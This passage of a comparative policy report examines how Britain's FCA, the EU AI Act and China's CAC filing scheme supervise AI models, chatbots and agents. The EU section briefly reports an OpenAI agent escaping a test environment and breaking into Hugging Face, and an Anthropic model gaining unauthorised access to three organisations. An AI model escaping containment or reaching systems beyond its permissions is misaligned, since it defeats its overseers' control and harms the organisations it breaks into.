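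Mills recommended that the FCA finish a review of these questions within three to six months, between early October 2026 and early January 2027. The review would examine how people use general-purpose models for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and what harm could follow. Lawyers would consider when a conversation becomes advice, and when a general-purpose tool counts as carrying on a financial business. The FCA would then decide whether to change its guidance, ask the government to change the perimeter, or leave things as they are.

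By early December 2026 the FCA had published no outcome. EconoTimes reports that the agency is including six of the seven recommendations in its current work, without saying which one it left out. Several of the FCA's statements since the summer indicate its likely direction.

The regulator considers general-purpose chatbots to be outside its remit, but tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it. General chatbots that give health advice in the United States likewise avoid rules that specialised tools would face.

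Fatchett (2026) disputes the FCA's position in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, though he accepts that there are "genuine legal complications". The legal definition partly supports his objection. For a company with no authorisation, advising someone on the merits of buying a particular investment can be a regulated activity even if the advice is not tailored to that person. A chatbot that recommends a named fund seems to come close to doing this. But a court would have to decide whether the developer gave the advice or only supplied a tool that produced it.

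In October Rusu asked the providers of general-purpose AI for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers". The FCA set no deadline. Disclaimers could correct the false belief that chatbots are regulated, but they would not improve the advice or compensate anyone. Also in October, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the agency would not advocate legislative change on AI (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026).

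That is hard to reconcile with Mills's longer-term proposals. Mills suggests that the FCA ask for direct powers under the Designated Activities Regime, through which the Treasury can bring an activity under FCA rules without requiring full authorisation. Another proposal would give the FCA direct powers under a 2024 consumer protection law that the competition authority enforces. Either could let the FCA deal with harmful financial answers without licensing the whole of OpenAI. Both would probably need the government to change the law.

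The FCA has been firmer about AI agents that act. On 24 November it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA's main concern is agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Some agents will need authorisation at launch, and others may come to need it as they develop. A technology company does not avoid this requirement by calling itself a provider (Stan, *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, 2026). If a regulated firm uses an agent, the obligations stay with the firm and its senior managers (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026).

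A developer may therefore need a licence if its agent moves a customer's savings, but may not need one if its chatbot persuades the customer to move them, even though the customer could lose the same amount either way.

### The Treasury Committee and critical third parties

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, had criticised this cautious approach in January 2026. It concluded that the government, the Bank of England and the FCA were exposing consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm by waiting to see what happened. More than three-quarters of British financial firms were already using AI. The Committee made three main demands:

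- The FCA should publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on how much senior managers need to know about the systems they answer for.
- The Bank of England and the FCA should run stress tests that simulate an AI-related shock.
- The Treasury should designate major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of 2026.

The Bank first replied that it had already taken steps to assess the risks. The FCA welcomed the Committee's attention to AI but had long opposed AI-specific rules. Its October examples of good practice provide some of the guidance the Committee wanted, but they leave a senior manager less certain than a rule would. Mills recommends scenario exercises, close to the stress tests, in which regulators rehearse their response to AI incidents.

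The critical third parties regime lets the financial regulators oversee some suppliers directly. It exists because a bank can manage its own contract with a cloud company but can do little about thousands of other firms depending on the same company. In October 2025, a failure at Amazon Web Services disrupted several British banks at once.

The Treasury may designate a supplier if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the British financial system or confidence in it. It usually acts on the regulators' recommendation but does not have to wait for one. The rules took effect in January 2025, but the Treasury had not designated any suppliers when the Committee reported a year later.

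The first four designations, which took effect on 13 July 2026, cover Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited and Oracle Corporation UK Limited. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA jointly oversee these companies, which must identify and manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed, particularly during major incidents. Regulators can gather information and assess how well the services would withstand disruption. Banks still have to check their suppliers and plan for failures themselves.

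The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* states that designation as a critical third party "is not the same as authorisation" and that oversight covers only the resilience of services to financial firms. The regulators can ask whether a service will stay available, but the regime gives them no power over the quality of a model's answers.

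| What goes wrong | Who can act |
|---|---|
| A designated cloud company fails and several banks lose their AI systems | All three regulators, directly against the cloud company |
| A bank's chatbot misleads customers about their debts | The FCA, against the bank |
| A new version of a model makes the same errors at ten banks | The FCA and the PRA, against each bank, but not against the developer for the quality of its model |
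| A general chatbot recommends an unsuitable pension transfer | Probably not the FCA, on its current view; consumer law may apply |

As of early December 2026, the FCA listed only the four July designations, so the Treasury had not designated any company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. But Google develops its own models, and the large cloud companies sell access to other developers' models, so resilience rules may cover some of the services through which banks use AI.

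The test does not exclude AI developers. Mills describes the regime as "technology agnostic", and firms told the review that they depended on a small group of American models. If most large banks ran their customer service on one developer's model, the model's sudden withdrawal could well meet the test. The developer would then have to show that it could keep the service running. Parliament would have to extend the regime to address a model that ran reliably but gave bad advice. Mills suggests that the FCA consider asking the government to strengthen its powers under the regime.

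A model can also threaten banks that do not use it. Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, led the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury to contact the largest financial firms urgently about cyber security, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026). The regulators could press banks to repair their systems, but they had to rely on Anthropic's cooperation for anything that depended on the developer, such as who got access to the model and when.

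## The EU AI Act: one authority for models, many for systems

Unlike Britain, the European Union has a regulator for the developers of AI models. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and only the European Commission, the EU's executive, may enforce those duties. Authorities in the 27 member states supervise most of the systems that companies build from these models and most of the organisations that use those systems. An amendment in July 2026 put the Commission in charge of supervising more of the systems, so who supervises a chatbot now depends partly on whether the same company made both the chatbot and its underlying model.

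### The Commission's powers over models

The Act calls a company a "provider" if it develops a model or a system and puts it on the market. OpenAI is the provider of its models, and a bank that builds a chatbot on one of them is the provider of the chatbot.

Under Article 53, every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Under Article 55, developers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can designate others. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research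 service, gives harm to democratic processes as an example of such a risk.

None of these duties depends on a model's intended use, so they suit general-purpose models.

Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to enforce the model rules and requires it to entrust the work to its AI Office, as activeMind.legal's *Article 88* sets out. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that become progressively stronger:

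1. Under Article 91, the AI Office can demand documents and other information from a developer.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient or if its panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk. The developer must give access, including to source code if the office asks for it.
3. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In the most extreme cases it can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

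The Commission can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and the enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm WSGR.

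Developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. In this respect the Act is closer to American vehicle regulation than to the approval of medicines. Many large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that describes how to comply. As of May 2026, Meta was the most prominent developer that had not signed. Christoph notes that companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information. The Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers in reserve.

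### National authorities and AI systems

The rules for systems depend on their purpose. The Act bans a few practices and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include those that score people's credit, sort job applicants or act as safety components in regulated products. It sets lighter transparency requirements for chatbots and no specific requirements for most other software.

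Deployers of high-risk systems have duties too. A bank that bought credit-scoring software, for example, would have to follow the maker's instructions and assign competent staff to oversee it.

Each member state must name a market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on the market. It can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. Each state must also name a notifying authority, which designates the independent bodies that assess certain high-risk systems before sale. Marcelin notes that a separate authority may check systems in some fields, such as finance and law enforcement. A bank's high-risk system will therefore usually come under the financial supervisor that already oversees the bank.

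### Links between the two levels

A national authority investigating a chatbot and the company that built the chatbot may both need facts that only the model's developer has. The Act gives each of them ways to get help.

| Provision | Who can use it | What they can get |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53 | A company that builds a system on a model | Information from the developer about the model's capabilities and limits |
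| Article 89(2) | The same company | An examination by the Commission of its complaint that the developer broke the model rules |
| Article 88(2) | A national authority | The use of the Commission's powers over the developer, if the Commission agrees |
| Article 75(2) | A national authority that suspects a breach by a general-purpose system with a possible high-risk use | Cooperation from the AI Office in evaluating the system |
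| Article 75(3) | A national authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model | Whatever information the AI Office considers relevant, within 30 days |

The Act requires developers to give information about a model to companies that build on it, whereas under the British rules a bank depends on its contract for such information. Developers that publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the Act's duty unless the model poses systemic risk.

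Two requirements limit the complaints route. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires complainants to identify themselves, which may deter a small company from accusing a supplier it depends on. The complaint must also allege a breach of the law. If a bank finds that a model misstates interest rates, the developer has not necessarily broken any rule, so the bank may have no grounds for a complaint.

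Members of the public have no equivalent way to complain about models. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts complaints about systems that the AI Office supervises, such as some chatbots, but not about alleged breaches of the rules for models.

### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

A company that fine-tunes a model may become the provider of the modified version, with a developer's duties. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold of more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. The company's duties would generally cover only the modification, so it would document its own changes and training data rather than the whole model.

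If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines replace it with a third of 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

Few companies will reach these thresholds. A bank that fine-tunes a large model on its own call transcripts would use a tiny fraction of the computing that went into the original model. The rule spares such companies paperwork they could not easily do, and they can measure their computing in advance. But computing is a poor measure of danger, since light fine-tuning can bypass a model's safety guardrails. The FDA's 2011 rule on medical data systems sets a much lower bar for becoming a manufacturer.

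Article 25 sets a separate rule for high-risk systems. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, modifies one substantially, or gives another system a high-risk purpose. A bank that used a general chatbot to score loan applicants would therefore take on the provider's duties, even if it had not changed the model. The original provider would have to cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. Suppliers of components must also agree in writing what information and technical help they will give. The 2026 amendment introduced fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching either of these last two duties.

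### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The amendment is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it in November 2025. Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July.

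The original Act already let the AI Office supervise a system if the same provider had developed the model (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*). The amendment makes that authority exclusive and extends it. The current text covers two groups of systems (European Commission, *Article 75*).

The first group consists of systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, also developed the model. ChatGPT is an example, since OpenAI develops both the product and its models. Because the rule covers affiliated companies, a developer cannot change supervisors just by putting its chatbot in a subsidiary. Before 2008, American mortgage lenders could change supervisors by switching charters.

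The second group consists of systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that qualify as one. The Commission designates these platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, belongs to both groups because X and Grok's developer are part of the same corporate group.

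National authorities keep some systems in the first group:

- systems related to products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices;
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply;
- systems provided by law enforcement, border authorities or financial institutions, to the extent that they fall under Article 74(6), the provision on financial supervisors;
- systems for the administration of justice.

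Article 75 does not list these exceptions for systems in very large platforms. The European Data Protection Supervisor continues to oversee systems that EU institutions use.

The amendment also gives the AI Office powers to act as a market surveillance authority. Its staff can enter business premises, copy records, question employees and order a company to give access to a system. They can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies, and recover the cost of an investigation from a company that broke the rules. The office must notify a country's authority before ordering a system off that country's market.

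A national authority that suspects a breach by one of these systems can no longer pursue it alone under the Act. It can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will act. Providers of high-risk systems in these groups report serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority in the provider's country.

### A bank's debt-advice chatbot

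Suppose a Portuguese bank builds a debt-advice chatbot on a model from an unrelated developer. The chatbot tells a customer to stop paying her mortgage so that she can clear her credit card, and she falls into arrears.

The bank is both the provider and the deployer of the chatbot, so Portuguese authorities supervise it in both roles. But the AI Act gives them little to enforce. A chatbot that only gives advice is probably not high-risk, and the Act does not generally require its answers to be correct. Since 2 August 2026, the bank has had to tell customers that they are talking to an AI. The Act also prohibits systems that exploit people's financial or social vulnerability in ways that cause significant harm, but a careless answer about mortgages is unlikely to qualify.

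The authorities that enforce banking and consumer law are better placed to investigate the advice. They can ask whether the bank tested the chatbot and treated the customer fairly, much as the FCA could in Britain.

Only the AI Office can investigate the developer under the Act's model rules. Suppose the developer knew that its model often confused secured and unsecured debts, but left this out of the documentation it gave the bank. The bank could complain, and the Portuguese authority could ask the Commission to use its powers. The AI Office could then order the developer to correct the documentation, but it could not use Article 53 to demand a model that gives better debt advice. It might be able to require more if the fault amounted to a systemic risk, but bad answers at one bank would not meet that test.

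If the chatbot also scored customers' creditworthiness, it would probably be a high-risk system, and the financial supervisor would normally enforce the AI Act's requirements as well as banking law. If the developer refused to explain the model, the supervisor could get the relevant information through the AI Office within 30 days. But the main requirements for such systems do not apply until December 2027.

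### The same chatbot run by the developer

Now suppose the developer offers the debt-advice chatbot directly to the public. The AI Office then supervises both the chatbot and the model. The exception for financial institutions applies only if the developer is one. The customer can complain to the AI Office, but the Portuguese AI authority cannot open its own case under the Act.

The AI Office could now inspect the chatbot's instructions and filters along with the model in a single investigation. It would have no more power over the quality of the advice, because the Act's requirements for the chatbot are the same whoever runs it. A financial supervisor's power to act would depend on whether the developer needed a licence, which is the same question the FCA faces with general chatbots.

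A bank might also offer its customers a finished chatbot that the developer built. Different authorities would then supervise the developer and the bank for the same system, because under the amendment, national authorities supervise deployers outside the provider's corporate group.

| | Bank builds it on another company's model | Developer offers it to the public | Bank uses the developer's finished chatbot |
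|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on the model | AI Office, over the developer | AI Office, over the developer | AI Office, over the developer |
| Duties on the chatbot's provider | National authority, over the bank | AI Office, over the developer | AI Office, over the developer |
| Duties on the chatbot's deployer | National authority, over the bank | AI Office, over the developer | National authority, over the bank |
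| Quality of the advice | Financial and consumer authorities, over the bank | Consumer authorities, and financial ones if the developer needs a licence | Financial and consumer authorities, mainly over the bank |

Read literally, the amendment would split the supervision of a bank that trained its own general-purpose model. The AI Office would supervise the bank's chatbot, while the financial supervisor would keep its credit-scoring system. Article 74(6) concerns high-risk systems, so the exception for financial institutions may not cover a chatbot that only gives advice.

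### Whether the authorities are ready

Member states had to name their authorities and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, the Commission's list had contact points for eight of the 27 states, according to Marcelin. The other states may have appointed one without yet notifying the Commission. The gap matters more since the amendment, because national authorities must now send their requests to the AI Office through the contact point.

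The AI Office is also small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that would use the new powers over models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports a similar number working on AI safety. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, and notes that the systems transferred by the amendment add to the work. The amendment requires the Commission to give the office adequate resources, subject to the normal budget procedure.

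Delays also led legislators to postpone the high-risk rules. Technical standards were late, and many countries had not set up their authorities. For systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, the rules start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before those dates will generally be exempt until their makers change the design significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

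The Commission can already investigate developers, but because of the delay, national authorities will have no high-risk requirements to enforce for another year. The 30-day route to information about models will have little use until then, because it exists for investigations of high-risk systems.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The unit has 36 people, so that is almost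 one company per person. Such requests come before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). By early December, the Commission had not announced a fine under the model rules.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) relays a report that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily but that the AI Office found them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies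 monitor the use of their models.

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 55 requires developers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use. Its case would be stronger if a model involved was already on sale. But the lawyers have identified a weakness in the Act, which mostly takes effect when a company releases something. California, by contrast, regulates driverless cars before their release by requiring a permit to test them on public roads.

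The Commission has also used its powers over platforms, opening an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act in January 2026 after manipulated sexual images appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Digital Omnibus added a ban on systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, which has been in force since 2 December 2026. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such images because they lack reasonable safeguards. The AI Office can now enforce it against Grok's provider while other Commission officials examine the platform. But officials may use information they gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

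### Arguments about centralising

The Commission's main argument for central supervision is that the same expertise is useful for models and for the products that developers build from them. An office that has evaluated a model should be quicker to understand the same developer's chatbot. The amendment's recitals also cite the reach of these systems and the need for consistent enforcement. If 27 authorities each investigated ChatGPT, they could reach different conclusions, and a small country might not have the engineers to investigate. Christoph adds that enforcement of the EU's data protection law has suffered from fragmentation and under-resourced national authorities.

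These are good reasons to centralise supervision of a few products that work the same way everywhere. They apply less well to systems that depend on local institutions, and the amendment's exceptions reflect that. A financial supervisor, for example, knows the bank and the law on lending, even if it knows little about language models.

The disadvantage is that no other regulator can use the Act if the AI Office is slow. California's DMV could ban Waymo from freeways without waiting for NHTSA, but a national AI authority can only ask the AI Office to act against ChatGPT and wait up to four months for an answer. National regulators keep their powers under other laws, so Italy's data protection authority could still order a chatbot to stop, as it did in 2023, but those laws may not cover the harm.

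CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that agents do not fit neatly into either the "high-risk system" or the "general-purpose model" category, and that much of their risk comes from how people deploy them. For example, a start-up might build an agent on another company's model to run errands for customers. The agent has no single intended purpose, so it may not count as high-risk, but if it had access to a bank account, it could empty the account. The AI Office could examine the model, but the danger comes largely from the tools and permissions that the start-up added. The start-up's national authority could examine those, but might find no detailed requirement that applies to them.

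Central supervision helps when the developer builds the agent, because one office can then examine the model, tools and permissions together, but it does not help the start-up's customers. The amendment mentions agentic AI in a list of codes that assessment bodies use to describe their expertise, but it creates no separate duties for agents.

CERRE recommends that AI regulation not favour one way of organising the supply chain over another without a clear justification. It accepts that making one company primarily responsible before sale can avoid duplicated work, but wants all the companies involved to share information and cooperate afterwards. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) likewise separates the duties of model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, using principles that include control and foreseeability.

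Under the amended Act, two identical chatbots can have different supervisors because one maker trained its own model and the other bought one. Both makers have the same legal duties, but one could still be favoured in practice if either the AI Office or the national authorities enforce them more strictly than the other. Exchanging information would reduce that risk, but the Act's formal routes for doing so mostly begin with a suspected breach or a stalled investigation. They do not require a company that buys a model to tell its developer about an agent's near misses, or the developer to warn other companies that use the same model.

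## China: filing a model and registering an application built on it

In the EU, a company that builds a chatbot has the same duties whichever model it buys, but in China its duties before launch depend on the model. If the developer has already filed the model with the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the company can register its chatbot with a local CAC office without submitting its own safety assessment. A chatbot built on an unfiled model does not qualify for this lighter procedure.

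### Which services have to file

China has no single national law on AI, according to the Caixin news report *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (财新网, 2026). Its regulators have written rules for one kind of service at a time. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's overview, covers these rules from recommendation algorithms in 2022 to chatbots that imitate human companions in 2026.

The filing scheme is based on the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. The Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not companies or universities that use generative AI only in their own work.

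The provider of a service offered to the public must file if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", meaning that it could influence what people think or help them to organise. This requirement does not depend on how much computing was used in training or on the intended use.

The Measures may still cover a developer that sells only to businesses. The Chinese law firm 汉坤 (2023) advised that regulators may well treat a product as a public service if a business customer uses it to serve the public, for example in customer support. A company that puts its own interface on someone else's model can also count as a provider.

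### What a developer submits

Guangzhou's industry bureau describes the procedure in a guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* (广州市工业和信息化局):

1. The developer gets a form from the provincial CAC office and carries out its own safety assessment.
2. It submits the assessment report, its user agreement and privacy policy, the rules its staff followed when labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also describes its algorithm, training data and content moderation.
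3. It gives officials test accounts, some with its moderation switched on and some without.
4. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the developer changes the documents or the model and tries again.
5. The national CAC reviews the documents again, carries out its own technical assessment and issues a filing number.

China's "filing" is in effect an approval process, because a developer must pass two rounds of official testing before launch. This is closer to how the FDA treats a new drug than to how NHTSA treats a new car or the European Commission treats a new AI model.

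The accounts without moderation help officials distinguish a model that produces acceptable output from one that relies on a good filter to block bad output. This matters because other companies may later call the model without the developer's filter.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025, sets out what to test. A developer must check each source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The developer also needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, and at least 90% of the model's sampled, unfiltered answers must be free of all 31 risks.

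The standard also calls for two sets of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. The second set covers subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroes. It is meant to stop a developer from passing by making its model refuse anything sensitive.

### The lighter route for applications

The operator of an application that directly calls a filed model, usually through a programming interface, registers the application with a local CAC office. According to the Guangzhou guide, the operator does not have to submit a safety assessment report. Registration is attractive enough that consultants advise foreign companies on using it. AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, for example, explains how to build a product for China around an already filed model.

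The latest counts are from *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (国家网信办, 2026), the CAC's notice of 20 November. Earlier counts are from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
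| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In 2025 the CAC added 446 filings and its local offices added 330 registrations. In the first ten months of 2026 there were 520 registrations and 497 filings, with 224 of the registrations and 133 of the filings coming in September and October. A growing share of the additions is therefore products whose operators rely on someone else's safety assessment.

Applications already on the market must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number. If a model is found to be faulty, these labels could help officials find the products that use it. British financial regulators have no comparable public label showing which banks' chatbots run on the same model.

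### What the operator still answers for

Under the Interim Measures, the provider of a service is responsible for its output as a producer of online content, and registration does not transfer that responsibility to the model's developer. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the problem (for example, by further training the model), and report it to the authorities. The provider must also handle complaints.

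An operator that rents access to a model can add a filter or rewrite the system prompt, but usually only the developer can retrain the model. The Measures also count a company that offers a model through a programming interface as a provider, so both companies may be responsible for the same faulty answer, and each may wait for the other to fix the problem.

Criminal law can reach the operator as well, as it did the makers of the AlienChat app.

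Under the 2025 standard, providers must also police their users by suspending service to people who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy material. Developers cannot watch every conversation with a model that runs on a phone, so the standard requires software on the device that checks answers, keeps safety logs and updates its keyword list whenever the phone is online. The CAC counted three such phone services among its September and October filings.

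### Retraining a filed model

An operator that fine-tunes a filed model on recordings of its own customer calls is offering a model that the CAC has not tested, and it is unclear whether its application still "directly calls" the filed one. The November notice does not specify how much retraining would make an operator ineligible for the lighter route. The EU, by contrast, has published an indicative threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original model.

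The 2025 standard requires providers to have a procedure for repeating their safety assessment after important updates. But providers carry out that assessment themselves, so a model does not automatically go back to the CAC after an update.

Companies must also report changes to the details they filed. The CAC announced only one such change in September and October, when its list already held more than 1,100 services. Developers update their models far more often than that, so either most updates do not count as changes to a filing, or the CAC handles them without announcing them. Either way, the public list is poor evidence that the model now in use is the one officials tested.

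### Medicine: who may write a prescription

A filing number allows a company to offer a service to the public, but health authorities decide under their own rules whether a hospital may let the service treat patients. The National Health Commission issued rules on online medical care in 2022 (国家卫生健康委, *关于印发互联网诊疗监管细则（试行）的通知*, 2022), and provinces carry them out. Fujian's health commission has a provincial platform for supervising online care (福建省卫生健康委员会, 2024).

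In February 2025, as hospitals rushed to adopt generative AI, health authorities in Hunan "strictly prohibited" online healthcare providers from using AI or other automated methods to generate prescriptions. The order, quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Officials in China’s Hunan ban online doctors from using AI prescriptions* (2025), also required the providers to send electronic prescriptions through a provincial insurance system, which gives officials a record to inspect.

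Beijing had drafted a similar rule in 2023. *Beijing to Toughen Rules on Online Diagnosis and Treatment, Ban AI-Generated Prescriptions* (Zhang, 2023) reports that doctors would have to write prescriptions themselves, and a pharmacist would have to check each one before the patient received it. According to Asia Insurance Review, the city included the ban on AI-generated prescriptions in a set of trial measures.

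These rules govern use and apply whatever the status of the model. A hospital cannot avoid Hunan's ban by choosing a model that scored well in the CAC's tests. Utah has taken nearly the opposite approach, suspending its licensing rules so that software can issue some prescriptions.

A ban on automated prescribing is easy to understand and keeps a licensed doctor responsible. But it also rules out automation that might be safe and useful, such as renewing a stable patient's blood-pressure pills where doctors are scarce. It is also hard to enforce against a doctor who signs whatever the software suggests, because an insurance record shows who issued the prescription but not whether that person considered it.

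Hunan's order was addressed to online healthcare providers, so it does not clearly cover a general chatbot that tells someone how much of a drug to take. That leaves such advice to the CAC's side of the scheme. Under the 2025 standard, services used for medical information, psychological counselling or financial information need protection suited to their risks, but the standard does not specify what protection is needed for advice on drug doses.

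The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260 (网安标委), has begun to bring the two sides together. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on using AI safely, *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026). The drafters included AI companies, two large state banks, the National Health Commission's statistics centre and an education ministry centre.

### Safety or censorship

The list of 31 risks, with the minimum number of test questions for each, gives a fair idea of the scheme's priorities.

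| Type of risk | Number of risks | Minimum test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, violence, pornography and harmful falsehoods | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or revealing trade secrets | 5 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, including harm to health, reputation or privacy | 7 | 140 |
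| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information | 2 | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and a developer can choose how to distribute the remaining 870. If it wrote only 40 on accuracy, they would make up 2% of the full set. Because the 90% pass mark applies to all the risks together, a model could get all 40 wrong and still pass.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the final standard and an earlier draft, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. CSET concluded that the draft was mainly meant to stop AI from producing content the Communist Party finds objectionable, including pornography, hate speech, defamation and criticism of the Party's monopoly on power.

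That description fits most of the list, but the categories overlap with what other countries call safety. Regulators elsewhere also worry about chatbots that discriminate, reveal personal data or endanger someone's health. The final standard also includes ordinary security work, such as checking models for backdoors and monitoring for malicious inputs.

The 2025 standard's largest omission is dangerous capabilities. Its predecessor, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), told providers to be cautious about AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to AI's possible use in making malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these. The main requirements and risk list of the 2025 standard leave this passage out. They also drop an explicit rule that anyone building on another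 company's model must choose a filed one, though registering an application with the CAC still depends on the model being filed.

The criterion for filing has the same bias. A company must file a chatbot that discusses the news, because the chatbot could influence public opinion, but it doesn't have to file a far more capable model that it uses only internally, even if that model can break into computer networks. The EU at least places its strictest duties on developers of the most capable models.

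Still, CAC officials routinely get access to a model without its filters before the public can use it, and most governments have no such routine. The officials could add questions about weapons or hacking to their tests. A list of questions would not be enough to test what an agent does with tools, since the danger often lies in a series of actions.

### What outsiders cannot see

The CAC publishes running totals and a list of the services that have completed filing. The November notice does not give the number of applications refused, the reasons for refusal or any test scores. The figure of 1,245 therefore does not show whether nearly every developer passes at the first attempt, in which case the tests may be a formality, or half fail, in which case the tests may be keeping many bad models off the market.

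It is also unclear how closely officials follow the standard. CSET doubts that the standard's stricter measures are enforceable, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers and how quickly they release new models. Some enforcement is public, including court cases such as AlienChat's and, according to 汉坤, an app store's removal of nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps in 2023. But these cases involve products that lacked a filing or produced forbidden content, so they provide little evidence of what happens when a filed model gives dangerous medical advice.

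### The legislation announced in November 2026

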